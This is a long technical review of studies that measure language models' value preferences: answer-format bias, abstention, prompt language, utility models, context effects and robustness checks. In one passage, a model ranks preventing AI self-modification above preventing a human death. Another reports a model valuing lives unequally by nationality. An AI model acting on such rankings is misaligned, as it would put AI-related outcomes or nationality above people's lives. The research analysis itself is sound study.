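Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna's support for the cost-benefit action differed by 8 points depending on whether supporting it meant answering "yes" or "no", a gap that could be chance. Huang then replaced the words with neutral labels, such as A and B, and varied which label meant agreement. Luna now supported the action 42 points more often when that meant agreeing with the question. It tended to agree both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the same action. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this tendency in the original format.

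These results make it hard to correct a yes-or-no score with a fixed adjustment. An adjustment for the older models' bias towards "no" would make estimates worse for a newer model that tends to agree.

### What happens when a model may abstain

Most models hardly ever used a coin flip to choose between kidney patients when Dickerson and colleagues offered one. Models abstained much more often in *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), which asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. Models could choose a value or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of these two neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

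"Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, so a high rate of such answers doesn't show that a model lacks values. But many models also gave neutral answers in concrete dilemmas. Two versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model did so in nearly all of them, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly picked a side.

Listing "Depends" as an option probably encourages models to use it. Huang also asked models to state their decision in their own words, with no list of answers, and had judge models from two different families identify the decision. The models could have avoided choosing, but 97.5% of 23,035 responses contained a decision that both judges recognised. This is only a rough comparison with prompts that listed "Depends", because the studies used different models and dilemmas.

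Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values by how often each one won its comparisons, leaving out neutral answers. This can put a value near the top on little evidence. Suppose that truthfulness beats twelve other values, loses to two and gets "Depends" against privacy, while privacy beats creativity and gets "Depends" against everything else. Without the neutral answers, privacy wins its only comparison and scores 100%, which ranks it above truthfulness at 86%. If each neutral answer counts as half a win, privacy scores 53% and truthfulness 83%, so truthfulness ranks higher.

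If a model gives many neutral answers, it may be impossible to rank all the values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and connecting all 16 values takes at least 15 decisive comparisons. If a model answers one question per pair and more than 87.5% of its answers are neutral, there are too few decisive comparisons for a complete ranking.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers because keeping them would produce many ties. They then compared each model's ranking of the values in the abstract with a ranking based on its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With forced choices in both tests, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could abstain on the abstract questions but not in the dilemmas. Forcing the model to answer abstract questions on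 which it had no clear preference had probably added noise to the abstract ranking.

When models could abstain in both tests, the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to around zero or below for many of them. The rankings were unreliable because so few decisive answers remained, so the low correlations do not necessarily mean that the models' choices contradicted their stated values.

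Excluding unclear answers and refusals can also change a simple choice rate. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers from the reasoning model o1-mini on whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill several people. The model answered "yes" in 40.1% of cases and "no" in 19.4%, avoided a clear answer in 7.4% and refused to respond in 33.1%. Excluding the last two groups raises the "yes" share from 40% to 67%, so the model appears to favour pushing the man even though it advised this in a minority of its answers.

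That calculation assumes that the missing answers would have split between "yes" and "no" as the others did. This is doubtful if the model refused because the question involved killing someone, since that would probably also have led it to answer "no". Counting the refusals as "no" and dropping only the evasive answers gives a "yes" share of 43%.

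## The language of the prompt

A faithful translation of a prompt keeps its meaning, so if a model picks the efficient option more often in Swahili than in English, its measured trade-off depends on the user's language.

Most of the evidence comes from moral dilemmas, many of which weigh saving more lives against other considerations, such as the victims' ages. These dilemmas provide evidence about how models trade off total benefit against other values, but not about business efficiency. A limited search found no study that translated a business decision or an allocation problem and compared models' choices across languages.

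### Saving more lives in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human choices. As in Oh and Demberg's scenarios, a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. In most of the dilemmas, the groups differ in number, species, age, gender, fitness or social status. The researchers wrote 460 scenarios in English, used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages, and presented the two groups in both orders. To discourage refusals, they ended each prompt with the start of an answer, "it should save", for the model to complete.

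A model's preferences in each language consist of six percentages, one of which is how often it spared the larger group. For the seven Llama models, that percentage averaged between 74% and 83% across languages. The paper shows how it varied between languages only in charts. Its numerical measure of variation, a standard deviation across languages, combines all six preferences and ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. The choices of all 19 models therefore varied with language, but the measure doesn't show how much of the variation was in how often they spared the larger group.

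Some of the difference between languages may come from rewording alone. Jin and colleagues tested five paraphrases of the prompt's opening sentence on two Llama models in 14 languages. In about a quarter of cases, no more than three of the five paraphrases produced the same answer. A translation changes every sentence, so it would probably alter some answers even if the choice of language had no effect of its own.

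The study also gives each language a misalignment score, which measures how far a model's preferences are from people's. If *mᵢ* is the model's rate on preference *i* and *hᵢ* is the human rate, the score is

√( Σᵢ (*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)² ).

These scores had almost no correlation with the number of people who speak a language, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the models are not biased against less widely spoken languages. But similar scores don't imply similar choices. Suppose people spare the larger group 80% of the time and the younger group 70% of the time. In one language, a model's rates are 60% and 70%, and in another they are 80% and 50%. If the other four preferences match people's, both languages score 0.2, yet the model spares the larger group 20 percentage points less often in the first. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English and 0.57 in Maltese, but English was in a cluster of languages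 in which the model always put humans before animals, while Maltese was in a cluster in which the model gave animals more weight.

A model can match people fairly well by choosing at random. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) gave language models the Moral Machine dilemmas in ten languages, using translations from the experiment's website. MPT 30B, which had no clear preferences, was closer to the human results than Llama 3 70B, which had strong ones.

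The two studies also report opposite results for Llama 3 70B. It spared the larger group 83% of the time in Jin and colleagues' test, but tended to spare the smaller one in Vida and colleagues' test, in both western and eastern languages. The prompts may explain this. In the first test, the model named the group to save. In the second, it chose which of two outcomes would happen, so choosing a group meant running it over. If the model missed this and named the group to save, its preferences would appear reversed. Llama's other choices fit this explanation. In the second test it also favoured pets over humans and low-status people over high-status people, but in the first it did the reverse. If this explanation is right, the format of the question affected the result more than the language did.

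All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Two later studies that included newer models found that language still affects moral judgements, but they measured verdicts on a wider range of conduct rather than how often a model saves the larger group.

### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A model given a Chinese prompt usually reasons in Chinese too. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the input language and the reasoning language separately. They used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they acted wrongly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese moral benchmark. Each story had an English and a Chinese version, and the system prompt told the model to think only in English or only in Chinese. Nine models completed all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

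The table shows the average effect of changing one language while keeping the other fixed. The first two rows give the change in how often a model judged the author to be in the wrong. The last two rows give the share of individual verdicts that changed, averaged over the models' published rates.

| Measure | Change in story language | Change in reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, shift in overall rate (points) | 3.5 | 7.2 |
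| Chinese stories, shift in overall rate (points) | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| Reddit posts, verdicts changed (%) | 18.3 | 17.8 |
| Chinese stories, verdicts changed (%) | 16.1 | 13.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the language of the reasoning matters about twice as much as the language of the story, which is true of the overall rates but not of individual verdicts. Changing the story's language altered at least as many verdicts, but more of those changes cancelled out. Changing the reasoning from English to Chinese shifted verdicts toward leniency more consistently. A user wondering whether their own case would get a different answer in Chinese therefore has as much reason to worry about the story's language as about the reasoning's.

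One model, Ernie 4.5, accounts for much of the twofold difference. In a rerun with Google Translate on eight models, the reasoning language shifted the overall rate by an average of 7.8 points and the story language by 3.4. Without Ernie, the averages would be 4.9 and 2.9. Ernie also often failed to reason in English when given a Chinese story, so its results are harder to interpret.

The instruction also assigned a persona, beginning "You are a native Chinese speaker" or "You are a native English speaker". When Li and colleagues asked for answers in Chinese that applied English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to accompany lenient verdicts. Part of the effect could therefore come from the shorter reasoning, as in the mayor experiment, where a limit on length made the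 allocation of jobs less equal.

### Dilemmas from speakers of each language

When a model answers translated prompts differently, the translation itself may be the cause. To address this, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used both translated benchmarks and one with native versions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They compared the answers of 13 open-weight models with the majority judgement of people who answered in the same language. They measured agreement with a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers of each kind that are correct with the share of the correct answers of that kind that it gives, and equals 1 for a perfect match.

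| Language | Agreement with native judgements (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

These dilemmas were not translated, and each language had its own human standard, but English still came first by a wide margin. Models also did no better in Chinese on a benchmark that originated in Chinese. The highest score on that benchmark was 0.51, in Russian, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the original language of the judgements fully explains the differences.

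The native results support that conclusion, but they measure agreement with people, not how often a model favours total benefit. Agreement could also be lower in some languages because their speakers disagree more with each other, which would make the majority judgement harder to predict.

The Hindi score is so low that it may be a poor measure of the models' values. If a question has two answers and each is correct half the time, a model that always gives the same answer gets a weighted F1 of 0.33. So the models may have made little use of the content of the Hindi dilemmas, or often failed to give a usable answer.

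### Four explanations

Besides ordinary sensitivity to wording, there are four main explanations for why a model's choices change with language. They make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The difference shrinks with better translations and disappears on natively written items |
| Weaker ability in the language | Choices move towards chance or a fixed answer, and more answers are invalid |
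| Learned cultural norms | Choices move towards those of people who speak the language |
| Foreign-language effect | Choices move towards total benefit in any language the model knows less well, whatever its speakers prefer |

Translation errors probably explain some of the differences in Jin and colleagues' study. People rated the translations in 44 languages on a scale from 1 to 5, and Polish, Albanian and Amharic averaged below 2.5. But the ratings are unreliable, because Polish and Amharic had only one rater each, and English averaged only 4.53 even though it needed no translation.

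Another way to check a translated prompt is back-translation, in which the researcher translates it back into English and compares it with the original. Jin and colleagues did this with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but such measures can mislead. Li and colleagues found that "frenemy" and a reasonable Chinese equivalent, slang that translates as "plastic sister", scored only 0.43 out of 1. A high score does not prove that a translation is good either, because a single wrong word can reverse who lives and who dies while the rest of the text stays the same. Giving the model the back-translated prompt would be more informative. If its answer differs from its answer to the original English, translation has changed something that affects the response, although the error could have come from either direction of translation.

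Li and colleagues' two sets of stories provide a further test of whether translation itself makes models more lenient. The Reddit posts were translated from English into Chinese, and the stories from the Chinese benchmark were translated from Chinese into English. If models were lenient merely because a text was a translation, they should have been more lenient in English on the benchmark stories. Instead, 12 of 13 models were more lenient in Chinese. The choice of translator may still affect the size of the difference. Replacing the original translations of the Reddit posts with Google's reduced the average shift towards leniency from 5.6 points to 2.6, although this reduction could be due to chance.

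Weaker ability is a better-supported explanation, at least in some languages. It fits the low agreement in Hindi and the invalid answers in Vida and colleagues' experiment, where 38% of sessions failed in Arabic and 1% in English. But some of those failures had other causes. Gemini's safety filter blocked many of the Arabic prompts, and some models answered in Korean or Chinese characters when the instructions called for a digit. Jin and colleagues' finding about the number of speakers doesn't rule out weaker ability, because a language can have many speakers but little training text, and random answers can score well on similarity to people.

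The foreign-language effect comes from research on bilingual people. According to Li and colleagues' summary, people who consider a moral dilemma in a foreign language often make more utilitarian choices and judge others more leniently. A language model has no native language, but the main language of its training data might play a similar role.

The available evidence doesn't fit the idea of a foreign-language effect well. In Farid and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning, utilitarian arguments were the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty came first. Agreement was lowest in Hindi, so a foreign-language effect should have made the model's reasoning in Hindi more utilitarian. (Another model classified the arguments, and an expert checked 40 examples.) In Li and colleagues' study, models from Chinese developers, including Qwen, DeepSeek and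 Ernie, also became more lenient in Chinese. If Chinese is their stronger language, they should have become more lenient in English. But these models also learned from a lot of English, so it isn't clear which language should count as foreign to them.

Some individual answers fit the explanation that models learn different norms in different languages. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. A model called this censorship with everything in English, but approved of it with everything in Chinese, explaining that social media management in China emphasises "a clean cyberspace". However, Li and colleagues chose their cases for large reversals, and broader comparisons give this explanation less support. Vida and colleagues found that models' preferences did not follow the cultural differences in the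 human data. Farid and colleagues found only a few, inconsistent links between the models' decisions and the moral values of people who speak each language.

The platform case also shows that a faithful translation can add information. The story names no country, but a prompt in Chinese makes it more likely that the platform operates in China, where different rules apply. Similarly, a model asked in German about dropping a factory's second inspection might assume that German safety law applies. As with "cutting corners", a different answer could then reflect a different guess about the facts. A researcher could test this by having every version state the factory's country and the rules it must follow.

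## Do unstable answers reveal preferences?

A preference here means a pattern of choice stable enough to predict new choices, with no claim about feelings or desires. Some instability is compatible with having preferences, but researchers disagree about how much. A model may seem to have none if it judges a platform administrator differently in English and Chinese, or picks whichever kidney patient the prompt lists first.

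Some argue that a model has one set of values and that its inconsistent answers are noise. Others argue that the question's format largely determines the answer, so there is no stable value to measure. A third group argues that models have preferences, but that these vary with context or come from several competing rankings.

### One set of values plus noise

Mazeika and colleagues describe a language model's values with a random-utility model. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the language model values it, and this number varies from one answer to the next. The variation follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so it picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 with probability

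Φ( (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 50% when the two means are equal and approaches 100% as the first rises further above the second.

Suppose the mean utility of a safer supplier is 0.5 higher than that of a cheaper one. If *σ* is 1 for both, the model picks the safer supplier in 64% of runs. If *σ* is 0.5 for both, it does so in 76%. On this account, a model can pick the cheaper supplier in 36 of 100 runs without contradicting itself, because its preference for safety is weak compared with the noise.

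Mazeika and colleagues fitted means and standard deviations to some of each model's choices, then used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle like the one among Ana, Ben and Cal, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce.

Two further results suggest that the fitted utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B". When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict larger models' choices from their internal activity while they read each outcome, almost as accurately as from the fitted utilities.

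They also tested whether changing the prompt changed the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, replaced the labels A and B, and placed the question after long records of software work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. Most of these changes keep the question's meaning, so this is the right kind of evidence for a stable preference.

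However, the robustness tests covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the outcomes differ greatly in value. If a model ranks saving a child's life far above receiving a parrot under every version of the prompt, its utilities will correlate well across versions even if its choices between similarly valued outcomes change.

The exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues report are especially sensitive to such changes. They estimate, for example, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate these rates, they described the utility of *N* lives in a country by the curve *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is

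exp( (*b*₁ − *b*₂) / *a* ).

The exchange rate depends exponentially on the difference in utility, so a modest preference can produce a large rate. If *a* is 0.3 (an invented value), a utility gap of 0.69 gives a rate of ten to one. With a *σ* of 1 for each outcome, a model with that gap would still choose the less favoured life in about 31% of one-for-one comparisons. A rewording that halved the gap would cut the exchange rate from ten to one to about three to one.

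### Answers produced by the format

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether surveys can measure a language model's cultural values. It used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four ordered answers and human results from 15 countries. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each question with the options in both ascending and descending order. In some prompts they had to reply with an option's number, and in others with its text.

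They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the effect of each format change with the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. The format changes often had a larger effect than that. On a four-point scale, 0.114 is about a third of one step, so the average answer would shift by about that much if a third of the answers moved one step in the same direction.

This is a strong reason not to infer a model's cultural values from one version of a survey. If reversing the list of answers shifts a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries, a researcher who concludes that the model has similar values to people in Japan may mostly be measuring the effect of answer order.

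It is weaker evidence that the models have no values. Researchers can average out the effect of option order, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of indifference (see "Option order, answer format and the choice to abstain"). The human benchmark also compares national averages, which vary less than individuals do. The study didn't measure how much the same format changes would move one person's answers, so it can't show that models are less stable than people.

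Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly, through hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models then judged 600 pairs under several formats. The table gives the range of effect sizes across six cultural dimensions.

| Change to the hiring task | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Four, five or six points on the rating scale | 0.03–0.09 |
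| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.03–0.17 |
| Judging as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.06–0.37 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.02–0.77 |

Only the first of these changes comes close to a restatement, and it had the smallest effects, though Khan and colleagues describe them all as leaving the meaning unchanged. The third changes the instruction, because a career coach and a hiring manager have different jobs. Comparing two letters is also a different task from rating one.

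The larger effect sizes are also hard to interpret. Asking for reasons had a statistically significant effect of 0.283 on one dimension, while an effect of 0.298 on another was not significant. The published formula multiplies each average by its share of the answers before subtracting one from the other. If one condition has more answers, the formula can give a large effect even when the averages are equal.

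Khan and colleagues challenge Mazeika and colleagues most directly on the value of lives in different countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and on a five-point scale with a neutral answer. It ranked the countries unequally on the first scale but gave the neutral answer in every comparison on the second. Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses" to the way researchers ask.

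GPT-4o states no preference between nationalities when it can give a neutral answer, but this doesn't show that its forced choices are arbitrary. A hiring manager may sincerely claim to have no preference between two groups and still favour one whenever there is a single vacancy. If GPT-4o's forced choices stayed the same when the questions were restated, they would predict what it does when it has to choose, but they would be poor evidence of what it does when it can treat everyone equally.

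### Preferences that change with the context

A middle position is that a model has orderly preferences, but only relative to a context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered the same A-or-B questions while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no writing task. They could reason briefly before answering.

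In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and how democratic they were. Llama 3.3 70B's choices showed a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons between writing tasks. Paraphrasing the prompt produced a significant difference in 10% of tests (3 of 30), and changing the temperature did so in 5%. About 5% of such tests come out significant by chance, so Llama's choices depended on the writing task, but neither paraphrasing nor temperature had a clear effect.

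A second experiment estimated utilities for 50 outcomes using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

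Trhlik and colleagues also compared the ratio between the utilities of each pair of outcomes across the five contexts. For a typical pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this gap would appear even if context had no effect, because the largest of five noisy estimates is always greater than the smallest. Two contexts differed by a factor of 1.55 on average. These figures don't translate directly into dollars or lives. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, an outcome with twice the utility of $1 million is worth far more than $2 million.

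These results show that a trade-off measured in one context may not hold in another, but they don't establish whether the model's own priorities change. A model writing a Reddit post may choose the option that a Reddit user would choose, just as a speechwriter may argue for a policy they dislike. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what users expect.

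### Several rankings in one model

A model might also switch between rankings within one context. Suppose it follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

- safety, then fairness, then profit
- fairness, then profit, then safety
- profit, then safety, then fairness

A model's overall choices can form a cycle even if every answer follows a consistent ranking. For example, a model might answer each question using one of three rankings, picked at random with equal probability. From most to least preferred, these could be: safety, fairness, profit; fairness, profit, safety; and profit, safety, fairness. Two thirds of the time each, it would choose safety over fairness, fairness over profit, and profit over safety. The same paradox can arise when people with different rankings vote.

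Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. They also answered factual questions about city populations and isotope half-lives. The researchers asked each question in four wordings, with the options in both orders and randomly labelled.

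Chawla and colleagues first checked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if a model chooses A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 80%, it should choose A over C in at least 80%. The models' choices violated the rule more often than sampling noise could explain, even with the wording and option order fixed. The researchers conclude that a single ranking with noise cannot account for the choices.

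This conclusion is too broad, because their test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model gives each outcome its own standard deviation, *σ*, so it can break the rule. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. The language model then chooses A over B in 53% of runs and B over C in 97%, but A over C in only 63%. The mean utilities still give a single ranking with A on top, and the rule is broken because of the large noise in A's utility.

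A cycle in the majority choices would be harder to explain, because in the random-utility model the outcome with the higher mean utility wins more than half the time, whatever the noise. Chawla and colleagues report one cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They picked this case to illustrate the problem, though, so it doesn't show how common such cycles are.

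The better evidence for several rankings comes from predicting new choices. The researchers fitted statistical models with one ranking and with up to five, then tested them on pairs of items left out of the fitting. Using several rankings predicted these choices as well as or better than using one in most cases, with the largest advantage for the half-lives and the self-driving car dilemmas. But a single ranking was enough for some language models. In the dilemmas about protecting children and pregnant women, one ranking described Gemma 4 31B's choices, while Gemma 3 12B's required about two.

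A model's answers can follow several rankings without the model having several sets of values. It took nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have a correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. Both models were making inconsistent factual mistakes. A similar pattern in choices between cost and safety could come from competing values or from confusion about the options, and a better statistical fit can't show which.

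### People's preferences also reverse

People give unstable answers too. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often rank two gambles differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. For example, many people would choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $95, but put a higher price on the second gamble.

Choosing between two gambles and pricing them are different tasks, but they should give the same ranking. A person who prices the second gamble at $12 and the first at $8 seems to have a reason to choose the second. If they choose the first, and each gamble has one fixed value in their mind, they have made a mistake in reporting those values. The pirate example is different because someone can find a share of treasure acceptable and still prefer another pirate's share.

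A common explanation is that people construct many of their preferences when asked. They have no stored value for an unfamiliar gamble, so they work one out from whatever the question makes prominent. Asking them to price a gamble in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while asking them to choose between gambles draws more attention to the chance of winning.

Instability doesn't rule out preferences. People who reverse their ranking of two close gambles still prefer a 90% chance of $10 to an 80% chance of $10. Their reversals also tend to go in the same direction, so a psychologist who knows the question can predict the answer. Khan and colleagues' description of a model's answers as constructed therefore doesn't show that the model has no preferences. The answers could still follow from stable dispositions combined with the details of the question.

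The comparison with people doesn't show that language models have preferences. There is other evidence that people do, since they spend their own money, pursue goals for years and act without being asked a question. A model that answers at random would also be unstable, and the human experiments give no reason to think it has preferences. They also don't show that models construct answers the way people do.

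The human evidence also makes averages harder to interpret. If a person has no fixed value for a gamble, averaging the prices they give and the choices they make doesn't reveal one. Similarly, the average of a model's answers over many wordings is useful for predicting its average answer to a similar mix of wordings, but it need not correspond to anything in the model.

### What each explanation predicts

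A researcher can help separate these explanations by restating the question, changing how much is at stake, or trying to predict new choices from earlier ones.

| Explanation | Restatement | Higher stakes | New choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of values plus noise | Choice rates stay about the same | Choices shift steadily towards the side that gains | Predictable in any wording or context |
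| Answers produced by the format | Choice rates often move | Little or erratic response | Predictable only in the same format |
| Preferences that depend on context | Choice rates stay about the same within a context | Choices shift steadily within a context | Predictable within a context, less so across contexts |

A mixture of rankings makes similar predictions to the first row about average choice rates, but it also allows cycles.

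Successfully predicting a model's choices within one format is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because even a format that created the preferences could create them consistently. The portability test described earlier, which checks whether predictions hold under a new description, is much more informative.

### Raising the stakes step by step

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test 16 model configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For example, versions of a recession could range from severe to mild.

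When the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then had the models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version over the same unrelated outcome at least as often as a worse one. But the choice rate rose or stayed level through all seven steps of improvement in only 59.5% of cases.

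These failures are evidence against models having a precise utility for each outcome, but the 59.5% is a poor measure of how serious they are. A curve fails if the model chooses the improved option even one time fewer in 20 at a single step, while a model that ignores the improvements and always gives the same answer passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the lowest share of curves with a statistically detectable trend, 58.0%, so some of the curves that passed were probably flat.

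GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chatbot training, has the opposite problem: it passed in only 10.1% of cases, yet 87.4% of its curves had a detectable trend. The researchers calculated its choice rates from the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail.

Other results suggest that most models did respond to the stakes. Curves that never fall as the varied outcome improves fitted the choice rates closely, explaining 93% of the variation on average. Ajayi and colleagues also predicted choices left out of the fitting. In 91.8% of comparisons, their predictions ranked a run in which the model chose the varied outcome above one in which it didn't, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the outcome's seven steps. How good the outcome was therefore helped to predict the models' choices, as a preference would require.

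The results weaken Mazeika and colleagues' claim that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74.3% against 58.6%) and without (54.1% against 41.3%). Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

ManagerBench included a simpler version of this test with two injury rates, and all the models avoided harm more often at the higher one. Testing more rates would show whether harm avoidance increases steadily with the injury rate.

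### The priorities a model names

If a model has a preference between effectiveness and safety, researchers might ask it which matters more. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether such answers match the model's choices. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two public policies or two software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for the drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

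Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute from its choices in 400 problems per theme. In their formula, the log-odds of choosing option A are

*β*₀ + Σ *β*ᵢ *d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is A's advantage on attribute *i*, in steps, and *β*ᵢ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2, safety 0.8, and *β*₀ is zero. If drug A is one step better on efficacy and drug B one step better on safety, the log-odds are 0.4 and the model picks A in about 60% of runs. If B's advantage on safety grows to two steps, the log-odds fall to −0.4 and A's share drops to about 40%.

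The fitted weights correctly predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems. A rule that gave every attribute equal weight did worse, so the models did weight some attributes more than others. For GPT-5-mini without extended reasoning, the drug attributes ranked from most to least important were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute as the most important in less than 1% of answers.

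But the attribute that a model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches occurred in 42% of cases when two attributes contributed almost equally to a choice, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly dominated.

Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the inferred attribute differed from the one the model named, and removed each from the prompt to see which was the better guide to the model's choice. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named one. A model can therefore have a stable priority and describe it wrongly. This is also a reason for caution about studies that use written reasoning to explain a model's choices, such as the one on the pirates' treasure.

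The new problems used the same attributes and format as the old ones, and Freedman and Toni claim only that models have local priorities in such decisions. A company could use the fitted weights to predict a model's next choice between two similarly described drugs, but it would need further tests before relying on the weights when a doctor describes the drugs in ordinary prose.

### Restatements and changed instructions

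A shift in choices is evidence against a stable preference only if a model with a stable preference would be less likely to shift than a model without one, so it matters a lot what the researcher changed.

A shift in a model's answers after an instruction can be very little evidence about whether it has a stable preference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a stable preference for a safer supplier. A researcher tells it that only cost matters, and it picks the cheaper supplier at least 20 percentage points more often. If a model with a stable preference would shift this much 90% of the time, because it also follows instructions, and a model without one would do so 95% of the time, then by Bayes' theorem the chance that this model has a stable preference falls only from 50% to 49%.

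If the same shift follows a restatement, the calculation changes. A model with a stable preference has little reason to respond, so suppose it would shift this much only 5% of the time. Suppose a model without one would do so 50% of the time. The chance of a stable preference then falls from 50% to about 9%. (All these probabilities are invented, but the contrast holds whenever a stable preference makes a shift unlikely under restatement and likely under instruction.)

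Loaded wording falls somewhere between the two, because a model with a stable preference for safety may still take "cutting corners" to mean that a rule was broken. If the question itself changes, a different answer is also weak evidence of an unstable preference, since the new question can make the model apply a different standard.

Stable answers can also be informative. If a model keeps choosing the safer supplier after being told to consider only cost, that is good evidence of a preference, unless the model is cautious about everything. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly resisted such an instruction in ManagerBench, but it was also generally cautious, so this is weaker evidence of concern for people.

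Even if a model's answers change a lot when a question is restated, this is evidence only against a stable preference between the options tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly stopped choosing one allocation of six goods when researchers reordered the list, so it evidently had no stable preference for that allocation. It might still reliably prefer giving everyone something to giving one person everything.

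The writing tasks in Trhlik and colleagues' study are more like changed instructions than restatements, because an essay and a Reddit post have different purposes and readers. The shifts they found are therefore weak evidence against a stable preference, but good evidence that the measured trade-off depends on the task. A further experiment could keep the writing task but tell the model that its choice will be carried out and won't appear in the text. If the shift disappeared, the model had probably been choosing what suited the text.

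## How to build a robustness check

A robustness check measures how much a model's choices change when the question stays the same. Most of the decisions that make the check's result meaningful come before the model answers any prompts.

### What the estimate covers

The researcher first has to state which quantity the test estimates and which prompts the estimate covers. A company that will always use one prompt can run it many times, because it only needs to know how often the model picks the efficient option under that prompt. But a claim about how a model weighs profit against safety covers every reasonable way of asking, and the wordings in the test are only a sample of those.

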